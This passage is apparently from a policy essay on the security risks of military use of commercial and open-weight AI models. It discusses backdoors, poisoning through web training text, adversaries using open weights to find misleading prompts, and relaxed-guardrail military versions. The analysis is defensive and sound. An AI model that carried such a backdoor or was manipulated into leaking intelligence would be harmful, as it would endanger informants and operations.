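Baker said on the Stanford podcast that many of the best military uses of AI are uncontroversial, such as human resources, healthcare, logistics and auditing for an organisation of three million people. A company that did only this kind of work would never handle secret briefings and would have little reason to build special versions.

Unclassified records can still be sensitive. The health files of three million people would interest a foreign intelligence service, and a sudden rise in fuel orders for one port could reveal an operation. The model on the office network might contain the same backdoor as the one on the secret network. So this limit reduces H1 but doesn't eliminate it.

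Limiting work to defence is harder. In its principles, OpenAI rejects a firm line between offence and defence, on the grounds that the same capability can be either depending on its purpose. That is true of hacking in particular. The router flaws that Poland's cyber agency found with OpenAI's models would have been just as useful to an agency trying to break in.

A company can set a rougher rule based on who the customer is, for example by supplying a unit that repairs networks and declining one that attacks them. Soldiers move between units and share files, so some findings would reach the other unit, but the company could at least check whether the rule was followed. OpenAI's cyber defence partnerships with allies look something like this approach.

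These two limits differ from the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted. Those bans restrict how the military uses a model, which may matter more to the public than protection from hackers. But they do almost nothing for security, because a model barred from steering drones can still leak an informant's name.

A company could also refuse to supply versions of its models with looser safeguards than the public ones. OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models is narrower. Biddle found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank enemy fighters for drone strikes, while OpenAI's principles leave room for some targeting work under heightened scrutiny. To help with that work, its models would have to allow some requests that the public version refuses.

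A strict rule against relaxed versions would therefore end some military uses. People who oppose AI in targeting would count that as a success. For other work, it would mostly bring back the blocked cyber investigations and refused threat assessments that led agencies to ask for changes. It would make misuse by an impostor or a disloyal analyst somewhat harder, but would not affect the other four routes. A milder rule would keep the trained refusals and relax only the outside filters, for named people, so that the company or the department could switch them back on in minutes.

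### Spreading the work among suppliers

The Pentagon has already chosen to use several suppliers for its classified networks. This makes it less dependent on any one of them, but it also means more companies hold information worth stealing.

How much it costs depends on how the department divides its information. Take three suppliers, each with an independent 10% yearly chance of a breach, and suppose that military information worth 20 units of harm is at stake. If all three hold all of it, the expected harm is 5.4 (27% of 20), compared with 2 for a single supplier. If each holds a different third, the expected harm is back to 2. (This assumes that losing the same file twice is no worse than losing it once, and that the pieces reveal nothing extra when a spy puts them together.)

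Having a list of suppliers doesn't make them interchangeable. Wei and Shu suggest that the state should own the software around the models, including the parts that assign tasks to models, apply the rules, keep the logs and require human approval. Each model's answers would be put into a common format, so the rest of the system would work the same way whichever company's model produced them. Their test is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed a security check.

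This is sensible, and it would have made the break with Anthropic cheaper. But an intruder in the shared software could affect every model at once. A common format also tends to use only the capabilities all the models share, so the department might lose some of what made the best one worth buying.

### Models the military runs itself

The military can download an open model's weights and run them on its own computers, where the developer cannot see the prompts or withdraw the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that commercial and national security AI are diverging, and that open weights make closed, state-controlled national security systems possible.

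Enemies can download the weights too, so they can look for wording that misleads the model without stealing anything. The department also has to supply its own filters, monitoring and updates.

The Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* argues that downloading a model doesn't make a country independent unless it also controls the data, computers, testing, updates and legal jurisdiction. The article also says that the possibility of a backdoor is a serious purchasing risk for a military, even though nobody has proved that Chinese models contain deliberate ones. The best open model for hacking tasks in October was Chinese, so to avoid that risk the Pentagon would have to accept a weaker American one.

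For translation or sorting maintenance records, or as a spare until a replacement arrives, a weaker model may be perfectly adequate.

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armed forces may need to go further and use their own models, built without commercial ones. They quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. With its own model, a department could close the routes through web pages and contract workers by documenting its data and vetting its staff.

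Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the military models they propose would still make mistakes, and that people could still extract information from them by studying their answers. They ask governments to find out whether such models would be more accurate and whether they would protect intelligence any better. The building where the military trained its model would also become one of the most attractive targets for theft in the country.

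The deciding problem is probably that no armed force has enough checked documents to train a general chatbot. If the department filled the gap with web text, it would bring back much of the poisoning risk it was trying to escape. A small model for one task can avoid this problem. For example, a navy that wants to recognise submarines by sound already owns the recordings, knows who made them and doesn't need a general model.
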